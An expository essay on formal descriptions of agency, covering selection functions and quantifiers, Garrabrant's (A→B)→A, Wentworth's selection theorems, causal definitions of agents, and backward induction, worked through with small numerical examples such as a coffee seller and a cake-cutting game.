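# Selection functions, higher-order game theory and categorical cybernetics as formal descriptions of what an agent is

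## Background: agents as functions, and what a selection theorem claims

One can describe a decision-maker as a function whose input is the whole mapping from available actions to their outcomes and whose output is the action chosen. Escardó and Oliva, in *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, call such functions selection functions and give an overview of their mathematics. Other researchers have since used that mathematics to describe players in games who want something other than the largest payoff, a field called higher-order game theory. Two later theories, open games and categorical cybernetics, treat a player and its surroundings as parts that one can join together.

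Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, raises a related question. Evolution, markets and machine learning all produce systems that seem to have goals. What kind of system do these processes tend to produce, and what mathematical language could express the answer?

### Functions and their type signatures

A function turns each input into one output, and its type signature specifies the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" both take a number and return a number, which programmers write as number → number. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introductory essay, uses this pair to show that functions with the same type signature can behave differently. A function that counts the letters in a word has the signature word → number. The signature leaves out the rule inside the function,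 but it determines which functions can connect. For example, "multiply by 2" can take a word's letter count as input, but not the word itself.

To describe an agent, let A be the set of actions open to it and B the set of possible outcomes. A function p: A → B gives the outcome each action would bring about. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) call such a function a context in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, where they write X for A and R for B, as Escardó and Oliva do. Suppose a coffee seller can put her cart in any of three places and knows what each would bring in on an ordinary weekday.

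| Action a | Outcome p(a): takings in pounds |
|---|---|
| harbour | 40 |
| market | 70 |
| station | 55 |

Here A contains the three places, B is the set of numbers, and the table is p. The largest number in the right-hand column is 70, so max(p) = 70. Choosing the market yields it, so argmax(p) = market.

Both max and argmax are functions, but with an unusual input. Neither can do anything with one row; each needs the whole table, and the table is itself a function. A function that takes another function as its input is a higher-order function, and its type signature has an arrow inside the brackets:

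max: (A → ℝ) → ℝ

argmax: (A → ℝ) → A

The symbol ℝ stands for the real numbers, and brackets contain a function's input. The function max takes a table of numbers p and returns a number, while argmax takes the same table and returns an action. Hedges (2013), in *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals*, connects the two with the equation max(p) = p(argmax(p)). In the example, argmax returns the market, whose entry is the maximum, 70. Hedges also requires that the maximum exist, which it always does with finitely many actions. If the actions are all the whole numbers and p(a) = a, there is no largest entry, so argmax has nothing to return.

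On a wet day the values in the table might be 15, 30 and 55, and argmax would return the station. The seller follows the same rule on both days, and only p has changed. Escardó and Oliva therefore separate the rule from the table. Someone who always buys the cheapest fuel, hotel room and trousers is applying one selection function to three tables.

If we replace ℝ with an arbitrary set of outcomes B, the type of argmax becomes (A → B) → A, the general type of a selection function. A seller who looks for the lowest takings has this type, and so does one who goes to the harbour whatever the table contains. With three actions and two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, there are 2³ = 8 possible contexts. A selection function returns one of the three actions in each context, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 such functions. Only 72 of them return an action that leads to 1 whenever some action does. (In three contexts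 only one action leads to 1, in three others two actions do, and in the two where the outcomes are all 0 or all 1 any action is allowed, which gives 1³ × 2³ × 3² = 72.) Saying that an agent has this type is therefore a claim about its form, and leaves almost entirely open what the agent goes for.

### Utility functions

argmax needs outcomes that are numbers, or that at least come in an order, and most outcomes do not. Hedges and colleagues give the case of a traveller who cares about the price of a flight and also about the number of stops, so that each outcome is a pair. The coffee seller may likewise care about her hours. A utility function u: B → ℝ closes the gap: it assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Feeding the result of p into u gives a new table of plain numbers, and argmax can work on that. Suppose that the seller's utility is her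 takings minus a fixed sum for each hour she works.

| Action | Takings | Hours | Utility at £5 an hour | Utility at £8 an hour | Utility at £20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 40 | 2 | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| market | 70 | 6 | 40 | 22 | −50 |
| station | 55 | 3 | 40 | 31 | −5 |

At £8 an hour she goes to the station, and at £20 she goes to the harbour. The context is the same in both cases, so the difference in her choice comes from the utility function. At £5 the market and the station tie. Hedges and colleagues handle ties by letting argmax return the set of all best actions, here {market, station}. Its type is then (A → ℝ) → P(A), where P(A) is the set of subsets of A.

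In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it finds one at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever it finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A. For a finite set of options, a utility function that represents the preferences exists exactly when they are complete and transitive. Only the order of the function's values matters, so any other function that ranks the options the same way represents the preferences equally well.

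An order over outcomes is not enough to rank gambles. The encyclopedia's example compares two even gambles, one between utilities 2 and 4 and the other between 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the utilities represent only an order, the 5 can be replaced by 10, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3. Ranking gambles requires utilities whose differences are also meaningful, and these can be found by asking people about gambles directly. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. An agent that ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of such utilities maximises expected utility.

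There is also a dispute over what a utility function describes. Many economists take preferences to be just patterns of choice, so on their view a utility function summarises behaviour and does not describe what goes on inside the agent. Most philosophers, according to the encyclopedia, take preferences to be judgements that explain the choices. Which view one takes affects what one should look for inside a bacterium or a neural network.

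### Wentworth's programme

In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth (2021), an independent researcher in AI alignment, begins by asking what the type signature of an agent is. He uses the term more loosely than programmers do, to cover three things. The first, representation, is what the agent's main components are and what mathematical object can represent each one. The second, interfaces, is what passes between the components, and between them and the environment. The third, embedding, is how this abstract description relates to the physical system in which the agent exists.

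Goals are one such component. They are usually represented by a utility function, though Wentworth doubts that this is quite right, and even people who agree on utility functions disagree about the inputs. Some theorems define utility over the outcomes of bets, while AI researchers often define it over states of the world or whole histories of those states. Wentworth suggests that human goals seem to concern things that exist as variables in people's own world models. The world model is another component, usually represented by a probability distribution, and it raises the question of which physical things its variables correspond to. Another question is whether the agent searches for good actions inside its model or tries them out in the world directly.

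*Understanding Selection Theorems* illustrates this with two cleaning robots. Robot A judges a room cleanest with polish on the floor until it has applied the polish, and then judges the room cleanest without it, so it applies and removes polish endlessly. Robot B polishes the floor once and moves on. A comment on the essay describes this as a difference in type. B probably has a function from states of the room to numbers, and acts to raise the number. A may have a function from states of the room to a preferred next state, which allows cycles that would be impossible if every action had to raise a number. Robot A also treats its camera image as the room itself, so someone can fool it by holding up a photograph. This is a fault in how its world model corresponds to the world.

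Wentworth came to the problem through two examples. Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, asked him what people do not yet understand about agency, and he began with the bacterium *E. coli*. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists say that it gathers information and makes decisions, but their models are systems of equations with some feedback loops, and nobody knows how to get from those equations to anything one could call a goal.

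Wentworth's other example was financial markets. Well-known theorems seemed to imply that a market from which nobody can extract free money must behave as if it maximised expected utility, but when he looked for the utility function, he learned that there need not be one. If the traders in a market together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later 150 of each, the rate at which they will then swap Apple for Google depends on the trades they made along the way. Some sequences of trades leave more of the wealth with people who like Apple, and others leave more with people who like Google, so the market's preferences can differ even when its total holdings are the same. Wentworth could not give Filan a numerical example on the spot, but the mechanism is clear enough without one.

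Wentworth defines a selection theorem as a result about which agent type signatures a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. His examples of selection processes are natural selection, the training of machine-learning systems and economic profitability. *Understanding Selection Theorems* adds the example of a researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others. Such a theorem usually assumes part of the type signature and derives another part. The coherence theorems, for instance, assume that the agent deals with the world only through bets, and derive probabilities and a utility function.

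A selection theorem need not mention selection. It may describe the best possible systems, or show that for any strategy without a certain form, some other strategy does strictly better. Wentworth would then expect selection to favour the better strategy, "all else equal". This assumption about the selection process needs a separate defence, because evolution and training can settle on systems that are good but not optimal.

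Wentworth expects the programme to end in a few fundamental theorems of agency, and thinks that good enough selection theorems would go most of the way towards solving the hardest parts of alignment. Readers of the post raised two doubts that also bear on what came after it. A reviewer, DragonGod, argued that "agent" is too narrow a category, because training also produces powerful systems that do not fit it well, such as language models that have only learned to predict text. Charlie Steiner asked what stops Wentworth from modelling human beliefs as propositions on one occasion and as probabilities on another, depending on his purpose. Wentworth replied that the system under study may not fit the chosen model. If someone's beliefs form two separate peaks, a model that allows only a single best estimate will mislead whoever relies on it, however convenient it is. Wentworth sees a type signature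 as something to discover, while Steiner expects that people will mostly choose one for what they want to do with it.

### Two meanings of "selection"

Selection functions and selection theorems use the word "selection" in unrelated senses. For Escardó and Oliva, it means picking an element from a set, as the coffee seller picks the market. Wentworth means selection pressure, a process that keeps some systems and removes others. He told Filan that "selection theorems" was a bad name, though for marketing reasons.

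Both senses of selection can occur in one example. Suppose that a place for a cart costs £50 a day and that the town has many sellers, each with her own selection function. On an ordinary weekday, the seller who maximises takes £70 and stays in business. A seller who picks the place with the lowest takings takes £40 and soon closes. The choice of a place is selection in Escardó and Oliva's sense, and the closure is selection in Wentworth's. A third seller, who always picks the place with the second-highest takings, takes £55 and also survives.

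In 2022, *riffing on the agent type* brought these vocabularies together in response to Wentworth's call for selection theorems. It starts from (A → O) → A, where O stands for outcomes, as a first approximation to the type signature of agency. This type comes from Garrabrant's *(A → B) → A* and is the type of a selection function. The post concludes that an agent is a pair of selection functions. The epistemic one picks a forecast of what each action would lead to, and the instrumental one takes that forecast and picks an action.

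### Two questions

Selection functions, open games and categorical cybernetics each offer an exact vocabulary for agents, but it may not be the right vocabulary for stating what selection pressure forces a system to become. Wentworth described a similar problem with modularity to Filan. Organisms consistently turn out to be modular, and neural networks seem to as well, but he thinks researchers still lack the right concept of modularity and use rough measures borrowed from graph theory. He said that researchers can still prove theorems with the wrong concept, but the theorems will assume a lot and deliver little. A selection theorem about agents in one of these vocabularies would state roughly that, in environments of a given kind, every system that lasts has a selection function with a certain property. In the town with the £50 fee, the maximiser and the seller who takes second best both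 last, so the property would have to be one that they share.

Hedges and colleagues complain that economists tend to describe people as maximising utility whatever they do. If someone cares about how she earns her money, the economist adds the manner of earning to the list of outcomes and still describes her as maximising, even where her decision process plainly involves no maximisation. Hedges and colleagues instead take higher-order functions as basic and treat max and argmax as special cases. If every reasonable selection function maximises some utility, this approach mostly restates the utility description in new vocabulary. If many do not, we need an exact criterion for telling the two kinds apart, and then a reason to think that evolution, markets or training would favour one over the other.

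## The type (A→B)→A as a description of agency

In his short post *(A → B) → A*, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that (A→B)→A is the type of agency, by which he means consequentialism, or doing things on purpose. He calls the post a rant and warns that it will be sloppy and contain type errors. Other writers on agency were still citing it in 2026.

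Garrabrant first reads the arrows as causal. A→B then stands for the causal link from an action to an outcome, and the whole expression means that this link causes the action. For example, someone opens an umbrella because it keeps her dry. If umbrellas let the rain through, she would leave it closed, so the fact that umbrellas work is one cause of her opening it. Bayes nets, the usual diagrams of cause and effect, can't represent this because their arrows run from one variable to another, and here an arrow would have to start from another arrow. He suggests extending the diagrams with a Cartesian closed category, a mathematical setting in which the functions between two objects themselves form an object, but he is not sure that this works.

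The arrows can also be ordinary functions. The agent then takes a context p: A→B and returns an action, as argmax does when the outcomes are numbers. Garrabrant compares this to gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, though he admits the comparison is more of a stretch. Gradient descent takes information about how small changes in a system's parameters would change a score, and returns a small change in the parameters. One commenter thought natural selection was similar, since a mutation spreads because it raises fitness.

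### The smallest case

To see how much the function reading tells us about an agent, we can look at the smallest case worth looking at, which has two actions, left and right, and two outcomes, 0 and 1. A function of this type chooses left or right in each of the four contexts, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. The table shows what four kinds of agent do.

| Left leads to | Right leads to | Prefers 1 | Prefers 0 | Always goes left | Goes left unless both lead to 0 |
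|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | either | either | left | right |
| 0 | 1 | right | left | left | left |
| 1 | 0 | left | right | left | left |
| 1 | 1 | either | either | left | left |

A preference for 1 determines the agent's action in the two middle rows and allows either action in the other two, so 2 × 2 = 4 functions fit it. Another 4 fit a preference for 0. The remaining 8 give the same action in both middle rows, which no strict ranking of the outcomes allows. Two of these 8 are constant, one always giving left and the other always right. The other 6 give a different action only in rows where both actions lead to the same outcome, as with the agent in the last column.

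All 16 functions fit an agent that is indifferent between 0 and 1, because every action is then among the best. So if constant utility functions are allowed, every function of this type maximises some utility function, including the one that always goes left.

The type (A→B)→A requires the context to determine the action, but it doesn't restrict how. This excludes an agent that chooses by flipping a coin, and one that sometimes does nothing, unless doing nothing is one of the actions. It also excludes an agent that goes left on Mondays and right on Tuesdays in the same context, although that agent has the type on any single day.

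### What the agent has to supply

The function that returns its input unchanged has the type A→A for every set A, but a commenter on Garrabrant's post showed that no function has the type (A→B)→A for all sets A and B. If A and B are both the empty set, there is exactly one function from A to B. A function of type (A→B)→A would have to take that function and return an element of the empty set, which has no elements.

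A chooser of type (A→B)→A can look up where an action leads only if it already has an action, and the type does not provide one. If it has a single action and no other information, it can only return that action in every context. To compute argmax, it also needs a way to go through the available actions and an order on the outcomes.

Another reader asked whether any plausible chooser works without a search through A and an order on B. The reader's own candidate still uses the order, but scores each outcome together with the one just below it. A coffee seller following such a rule might choose the place that earns the most over the next one down. If three places would bring in £20, £60 and £65, she takes the £60 place, because it brings in £40 more than the one below it, while the £65 place brings in only £5 more.

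The argument also has a logical version, in which the arrow is read as "if … then". The type becomes the statement "if A implies B, then A", and a general-purpose function of this type corresponds to a proof of the statement without assumptions. The statement is not a law of logic, because when A is false, "A implies B" is automatically true, which makes the condition true and the conclusion false.

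A commenter then asked what extra knowledge K would let someone get from "A implies B" to A. In classical logic, where every statement is either true or false, K must imply A by itself. If K were true and A false, "A implies B" would be true, and together with K it would give A, a contradiction. On this reading, the agent's rule would already have to contain the action, and the context would contribute nothing.

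The argument relies on Peirce's law, ((A→B)→A)→A. The entry *Peirce's law* on nLab, an online mathematics wiki, notes that the law is valid in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic, which accepts a statement only when a proof of it can be constructed. The commenter also worked out the intuitionistic case, where the weakest sufficient knowledge is (A→B)→A itself, which does not imply A.

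Intuitionistic logic is the better guide to agents, because a rule for choosing does not by itself contain a choice. The coffee seller can know that she always goes where the takings are highest and still not know where to put her cart until she has the day's figures. Mathematicians call the construction that turns a set A into the set of all selection functions on A the selection monad. According to nLab's *selection monad*, it is also called the Peirce monad, because a map from those selection functions back to A would have the form of Peirce's law.

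### Why the agent must lose information

Garrabrant argues that any function of this type must be lossy, meaning that it sometimes returns the same action for different contexts. He derives this from a theorem of William Lawvere, which nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* states and proves. For sets, suppose that a function φ assigns a context to each action, and that every context in A→B is assigned to at least one action. Then every function g: B→B has a fixed point, an outcome b with g(b) = b.

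To prove it, take any g and build a new context q, with q(a) = g(φ(a)(a)). For each action a, this means finding the context that φ assigns to a, reading off where that context sends a itself, and applying g to the result. Since every context appears in the assignment, q must be φ(c) for some action c. Evaluating q at c gives

φ(c)(c) = q(c) = g(φ(c)(c)),

so φ(c)(c) is a fixed point of g.

If B has two or more outcomes, some function from B to B has no fixed point. For example, the function that swaps 0 and 1 has none. So no map φ from actions to contexts can reach every context. If a selection function returned a different action for every context, reversing it would assign a context to each of those actions, and any leftover actions could be given an arbitrary context. Every context would then be assigned to some action, which the theorem rules out. The selection function must therefore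 return the same action for at least two contexts.

A commenter pointed out that counting gives the same result when there are finitely many actions. The small example has four contexts and only two actions. Lawvere's theorem is needed only when A is infinite.

Another commenter objected to the word "lossy", writing that the result only means that different contexts can call for the same action, which is true of argmax and hardly surprising. For example, the seller goes to the market whether it would bring in £70 or £71. The commenter called the theorem "useless". I think that goes a little far, since the proof covers infinite sets and makes no assumption about what the agent wants, although this generality is also the theorem's weakness here.

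 The theorem holds equally for an agent that always goes left, so it cannot help to tell purposeful systems from others.

### Two agents in a circle

Garrabrant wanted the loss of information for a reason: two agents of this type, facing each other, produce a causal loop. Let the players have action sets A₁ and A₂ and receive payoffs in U₁ and U₂. Once player 2 has acted, player 1 faces a definite context, so the game supplies a function A₂→(A₁→U₁). It supplies A₁→(A₂→U₂) in the same way. Each player turns a context into an action, and the four functions join up:

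A₁ → (A₂→U₂) → A₂ → (A₁→U₁) → A₁

Player 1's action determines player 2's context and therefore player 2's action, which in turn determines player 1's context and therefore player 1's action. Garrabrant writes that this cycle makes no sense unless the agents lose enough information to avoid a contradiction, and he cites Lawvere's theorem as a reason to expect this loss.

The loss that the theorem guarantees is not enough to determine which pairs of actions are consistent. The whole round trip is a function from A₁ to itself, and a pair is consistent only if the trip ends at the action where it began. Three simple games, each with two maximising players who have two actions each, give different results.

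| Game | Round trip for player 1 | Consistent pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both players want to choose the same side | left → left, right → right | 2 |
| Each player does better on the left, whatever the other does | left → left, right → left | 1 |
| Player 1 wants to match, player 2 wants to differ | left → right, right → left | 0 |

In all three games, each player maps four contexts to two actions and so loses information. The contradiction still appears in the last game. If player 1 goes left, player 2 goes right, and then player 1 should have gone right. Game theorists look for consistent pairs of actions, which they call equilibria, and need some further device when none exist.

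On the causal reading, even a consistent loop is a problem, because causes normally come before their effects. Garrabrant returned to this problem in MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), using the example of two programs that can read each other's code and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program cooperates once it can prove that the other will. Garrabrant wants to say that each program's cooperation causes the other's. He considers giving each program its own causal order, with the two running in opposite directions, but thinks the loop is an important part of the situation.

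His proposed solution is to separate a thing from an abstract version of it. An abstract proof of cooperation comes before the programs actually run. In the same way, an agent's abstract model of the consequences comes before its choice, and the physical consequences come after. The agent puts up the umbrella because of a forecast, so the explanation doesn't require anything to travel backwards in time.

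Garrabrant does not think Judea Pearl's standard theory of causal diagrams can yet express this. An abstract version of something is usually computed from the detailed version, which suggests an arrow from the detailed to the abstract, but his examples need the abstract version to come first. Adding a second copy of the abstract version after the detailed one does not help, because nothing in the diagram then determines which copy is which.

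### The outcome aimed at and the outcome obtained

Once the agent's model and the world are separate, "the outcome" of a choice can mean two things. If f is the agent's forecast, t the true context, and k the agent's selection function, then, as a commenter on Garrabrant's post observed, the agent aims at f(k(f)) but gets t(k(f)).

Suppose the coffee seller expects an ordinary weekday, but it rains. She goes to the market, aiming for £70, and gets £30. With the right forecast she would have gone to the station and got £55, so the mistaken forecast cost her £25. Another commenter proposed a general version of this test, in which the chooser makes a choice using one prediction and the choice is evaluated using another, nearby prediction. This measures how sensitive the chooser is to error.

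The distinction also settles what should count as the input to (A→B)→A. *riffing on the agent type* separates a subjective reading, on which the input is the agent's belief about where its actions lead, from an objective one, on which it is how the world actually is. The rained-on seller maximises perfectly on the subjective reading but not on the objective one, since the station was the best choice in the true context. The essay's author tried to work out the objective reading but gave up, and reported not seeing how the actual future, as opposed to a forecast of it, could affect the past.

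An observer can sometimes predict an outcome more easily than the action that leads to it. One commenter gives the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, since a spectator can be confident that he will win without knowing which moves he will play. The spectator knows something about the outcome p(k(p)) without knowing the action k(p). The function that takes p to p(k(p)) has type (A→B)→B.

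### What the causal reading adds

A selection function gives an answer for every possible context, but an observer sees a system in only one context at a time. In the small example, suppose an observer sees a system go right when only right leads to 1. Eight of the 16 functions fit this observation. Four of them belong to agents that prefer 1. The other four also go right when only left leads to 1, and one of those is the system that always goes right. To tell the two groups apart, the observer has to change the context so that only left leads to 1 and see which way the system goes.

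*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) bases its definition of agency on this kind of experiment. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would choose differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any agent could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The function reading can describe the rock as a constant function, but the causal reading rules it out because the rock's effect on the water does not influence where it sits.

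Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

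Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that last over many trials, so the mouse can adapt, from changes made in a single trial after its habits have settled, when it cannot. Only a lasting change shows whether the mouse's choice depends on what its actions lead to. In their diagrams, this dependence appears as arrows from the rules governing later events to the rule governing the earlier decision, which they say closely matches Garrabrant's idea of the future affecting the past.

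Under this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, in the same way. The training process counts as an agent, but the trained policy generally does not, because once training stops it no longer responds to changes in what its actions lead to. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But the definition may place the agency outside the device that someone set out to understand.

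Philosophers had a version of the causal reading well before Garrabrant. Koons's *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (1998) starts from an account by Charles Taylor and Larry Wright, on which a behaviour occurs for the sake of a result when it occurs because it tends to bring that result about. Ruth Millikan objected that what something does now cannot explain why it is there now, and that the explanation must lie in what earlier instances did. Koons replies that a tendency is a standing fact about how the world works, not a present event, and that such facts can be part of causal explanations.

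Koons takes another objection more seriously. Ice in a rock can hold open the crack that allows it to stay there. The ice is there because it keeps the crack open, so it meets the Taylor–Wright condition, but nobody thinks it has a purpose. Fast water that keeps its own channel free of silt is a similar case. Koons responds by requiring that a thing's functions form a mostly harmonious whole, in which they support one another, and that this harmony help to explain why things of that kind exist, which is true of an organism but not of the ice.

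Garrabrant's later essay for MIRI describes an agent as something that models the consequences of its actions. This is a different way to exclude the ice, which has no model, but it also excludes thermostats and natural selection. Anyone who adopts this condition therefore has to give up the comparison with natural selection that the commenter found apt.

Even with the experiments, adaptation is a weak requirement. Only 2 of the 16 functions in the small example are constant, so the other 14 change their action in response to some change in the context. One of them is the agent that goes left unless both actions lead to 0. When exactly one action leads to 1, this agent goes left regardless of which one it is, so it pursues neither 1 nor 0. Excluding it requires a condition on the selection function itself that relates the actions it selects to the outcomes they bring.

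## Selection functions, quantifiers and choices made in sequence

The agent that goes left unless both actions lead to 0 has a selection function but no evident goal. To express what a selection function achieves, Escardó and Oliva pair it with a quantifier, their name for any function φ: (A→B)→B. A quantifier takes the same context as a selection function but returns an outcome instead of an action. The standard example is max, which returns £70 for the coffee seller's weekday table but not where to put the cart. When the only outcomes are true and false, "p(a) is true for some action a" and "p(a) is true for every action a" are also quantifiers, hence the name.

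### Attainment

Every selection function ε yields a quantifier. Let ε choose an action, then look up where that action leads:

φ(p) = p(ε(p)).

One can also start from a quantifier and look for a selection function that satisfies this equation in every context. Such a function attains the quantifier. For example, argmax attains max. A less obvious case is the quantifier "everyone" in "everyone in the pub drinks". A selection function attains it by choosing a non-drinker if there is one and anyone otherwise. Everyone then drinks exactly when the chosen person does, which logicians call the drinker paradox.

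Some quantifiers have no selection function. Escardó and Oliva give an example with two actions, two outcomes 0 and 1, and the quantifier φ(p) = 0 for every p. When both actions lead to 1, a selection function has no suitable action to return, because none leads to 0. In *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion, and Backward Induction*, they derive a general condition from this. If every action leads to the same outcome r, then the action ε picks also leads to r, so an attainable quantifier must return r in that context.

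The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The average satisfies it, but if there are two actions, one leading to 0 and the other to 1, the average is ½ and neither action leads to that value. If the actions are all the points between 0 and 1 and p is continuous, the mean value theorem guarantees a point where p equals its average. So whether an agent can have a given goal depends on its actions and on the contexts it may meet.

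In the smallest case, with the actions left and right and the outcomes 0 and 1, the condition fixes φ in the two contexts where both actions give the same outcome. In each of the other two contexts, φ can be either 0 or 1, so there are four attainable quantifiers.

| Quantifier | Value when only right leads to 1 | Value when only left leads to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| max | 1 | 1 |
| min | 0 | 0 |
| whatever left leads to | 0 | 1 |
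| whatever right leads to | 1 | 0 |

Four selection functions attain each quantifier, which accounts for all 16. The agent that goes left unless both actions lead to 0 belongs in the third row with the agent that always goes left, because they act differently in only one context and always get the same outcome. Requiring a selection function to attain some quantifier excludes no agent, since every selection function attains the quantifier computed from it. To exclude any agents, a restriction has to apply to the quantifier. For instance, it could require the quantifier's value to depend only on which outcomes are reachable, which is true of max and min but not of the other two.

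### An origin in proof theory

The mathematics began in proof theory, not in the study of agents. Kurt Gödel reduced the consistency of arithmetic to that of a calculus of higher-order functions, called system T. In a paper published in 1962, Clifford Spector extended Gödel's proof to analysis, which also deals with infinite sequences. The obstacle was the double negation shift, a principle that goes from "for each number n, nobody can refute B(n)" to "nobody can refute the claim that B(n) holds for all n". This step is trivial in classical logic, but a constructive reading requires a program that handles infinitely many cases together. Spector supplied one using a new kind of recursion, called bar recursion, over a tree whose branches are all finite. In *Bar Recursion and Products of Selection Functions*, Escardó and Oliva (2014) proved that one way of combining infinitely many selection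 functions is equivalent to Spector's recursion, in the sense that each can be defined from the other in system T.

### Two choices in a row

The simplest such combination has two selection functions. Suppose a driver chooses a petrol station, and the owner of all the stations then chooses which fuel to sell him. Escardó and Oliva describe this game without prices, so the prices below are added.

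| | Cheaper fuel | Dearer fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Station 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Station 2 | 4 | 5 |

Let A₁ be the set of stations, A₂ the set of fuels, and q: A₁×A₂→B the price table. The driver's selection function ε₁ is argmin and the owner's, ε₂, is argmax. The driver cannot apply argmin until each station has a single price, so the calculation begins with the owner.

Fix a station a₁. The owner then faces one row of the table, which is a context of the ordinary kind, and his selection function picks a fuel from it:

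s(a₁) = ε₂(a₂ ↦ q(a₁, a₂)).

The notation a₂ ↦ q(a₁, a₂) means the function that sends each fuel a₂ to its price at station a₁. Here s returns the dearer fuel at both stations. The function s is a strategy, since it fixes the owner's reply to each thing the driver might do. Putting it into the price table gives the driver a context of his own:

p₁(a₁) = q(a₁, s(a₁)).

Station 1 now costs 6 and station 2 costs 5. The driver's selection function can act on this, and a = ε₁(p₁) is station 2. The game ends with station 2, the dearer fuel and a price of 5. Escardó and Oliva define the product of the two selection functions as the result of this calculation:

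(ε₁ ⊗ ε₂)(q) = (a, s(a)).

If the driver could choose the fuel as well, ε₂ would be argmin too. He would compare prices of 3 and 4, go to station 1 and pay 3. This changes only the selection function for the later choice, not the formula or the table.

Quantifiers have a product as well, which nests one inside the other:

(φ₁ ⊗ φ₂)(q) = φ₁(a₁ ↦ φ₂(a₂ ↦ q(a₁, a₂))).

For the driver and the owner this is the minimum over stations of the maximum over fuels, min(6, 5) = 5. The two products always agree. Because ε₂ attains φ₂, the price p₁(a₁) equals φ₂(a₂ ↦ q(a₁, a₂)). Because ε₁ attains φ₁, the final price p₁(a) equals φ₁(p₁). Substituting the first equation into the second gives the nested quantifier. So if each player can attain his goal in every context he might face alone, the two together attain the combined goal.

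The combined system is again a selection function, with whole plays such as (station 2, dearer fuel) as its actions. The driver and the owner each optimise the price, but the pair does not. Suppose the same four prices were arranged differently, with 3 and 4 at station 1 and 5 and 6 at station 2. The owner would charge 4 at station 1 or 6 at station 2, so the driver would pay 4. The pair ends at 5 under the original arrangement and at 4 under this one, although the reachable prices are the same, so no utility function that ranks 4 and 5 differently can describe it. Raising every price by 1 gives the same result for 5 and 6, and so on up the scale, which leaves only a utility function that is indifferent to price.

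Moving in turn also removes the causal loop that Garrabrant worried about. In the game where player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, no pair of actions was consistent. If player 2 moves after seeing player 1's action, his strategy is to take the opposite side. Both of player 1's actions then lead to a mismatch, and player 1's selection function returns one of them, which settles the play. Player 1 reacts to a context that already contains player 2's strategy, not to player 2's actual move.

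### Backward induction

Game theorists call this method, which starts from the last choice, backward induction. Escardó and Oliva remark that the usual notation for it becomes unmanageable beyond about three rounds. With the product, it can be written as a single expression, ε₁ ⊗ (ε₂ ⊗ (ε₃ ⊗ …)), for any number of rounds.

In *Computing Nash Equilibria of Unbounded Games*, Escardó and Oliva work through a game in which Jeremy and Marie share two identical cakes. Jeremy cuts the first cake, leaving a smaller piece of size f. Marie either takes the larger piece or lets Jeremy have it. Jeremy then cuts the second cake, leaving a smaller piece of size g, and whoever did not have first pick of the first cake has first pick of the second. Both f and g can be any number from 0 to ½, so there are infinitely many possible plays.

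In the last round, if Marie has already had first pick, Jeremy gets f + 1 − g in total, so he sets g = 0 and keeps practically the whole second cake. If she has not, he gets 1 − f + g and cuts the cake in half. Marie can work this out, so she knows that taking the larger piece now gives her a total of 1 − f and waiting gives her f + ½. She takes it when f is at most ¼. Jeremy's total is therefore 1 + f for f up to ¼, and 1½ − f beyond that. He cuts the first cake at a quarter and ends with 1¼ cakes to Marie's ¾.

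The outcome here is a pair of amounts, and each player cares only about their own. For Jeremy, every reachable pair that gives him the largest possible share is acceptable, whatever Marie gets. Escardó and Oliva represent such goals with quantifiers that return a set of acceptable outcomes. A selection function attains such a quantifier when the outcome of its choice always belongs to that set.

Their main theorem covers any game with a fixed number of rounds. A strategy prescribes a move after every possible history. It is optimal if, at every position, following it from there leads to an outcome that is acceptable under that round's quantifier, in the context created by the strategy's later moves. If each round k has a selection function εₖ that attains its quantifier, the theorem gives an optimal strategy. At each position, the player to move applies the product of the remaining selection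 functions to the rest of the game and plays the first move of the result.

When all the players maximise their own payoffs, the theorem yields a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, even at positions that play never reaches. If a quantifier is unattainable, there may be no optimal strategy. For example, a one-round game with the quantifier φ(p) = 0 has no optimal strategy if every move leads to 1.

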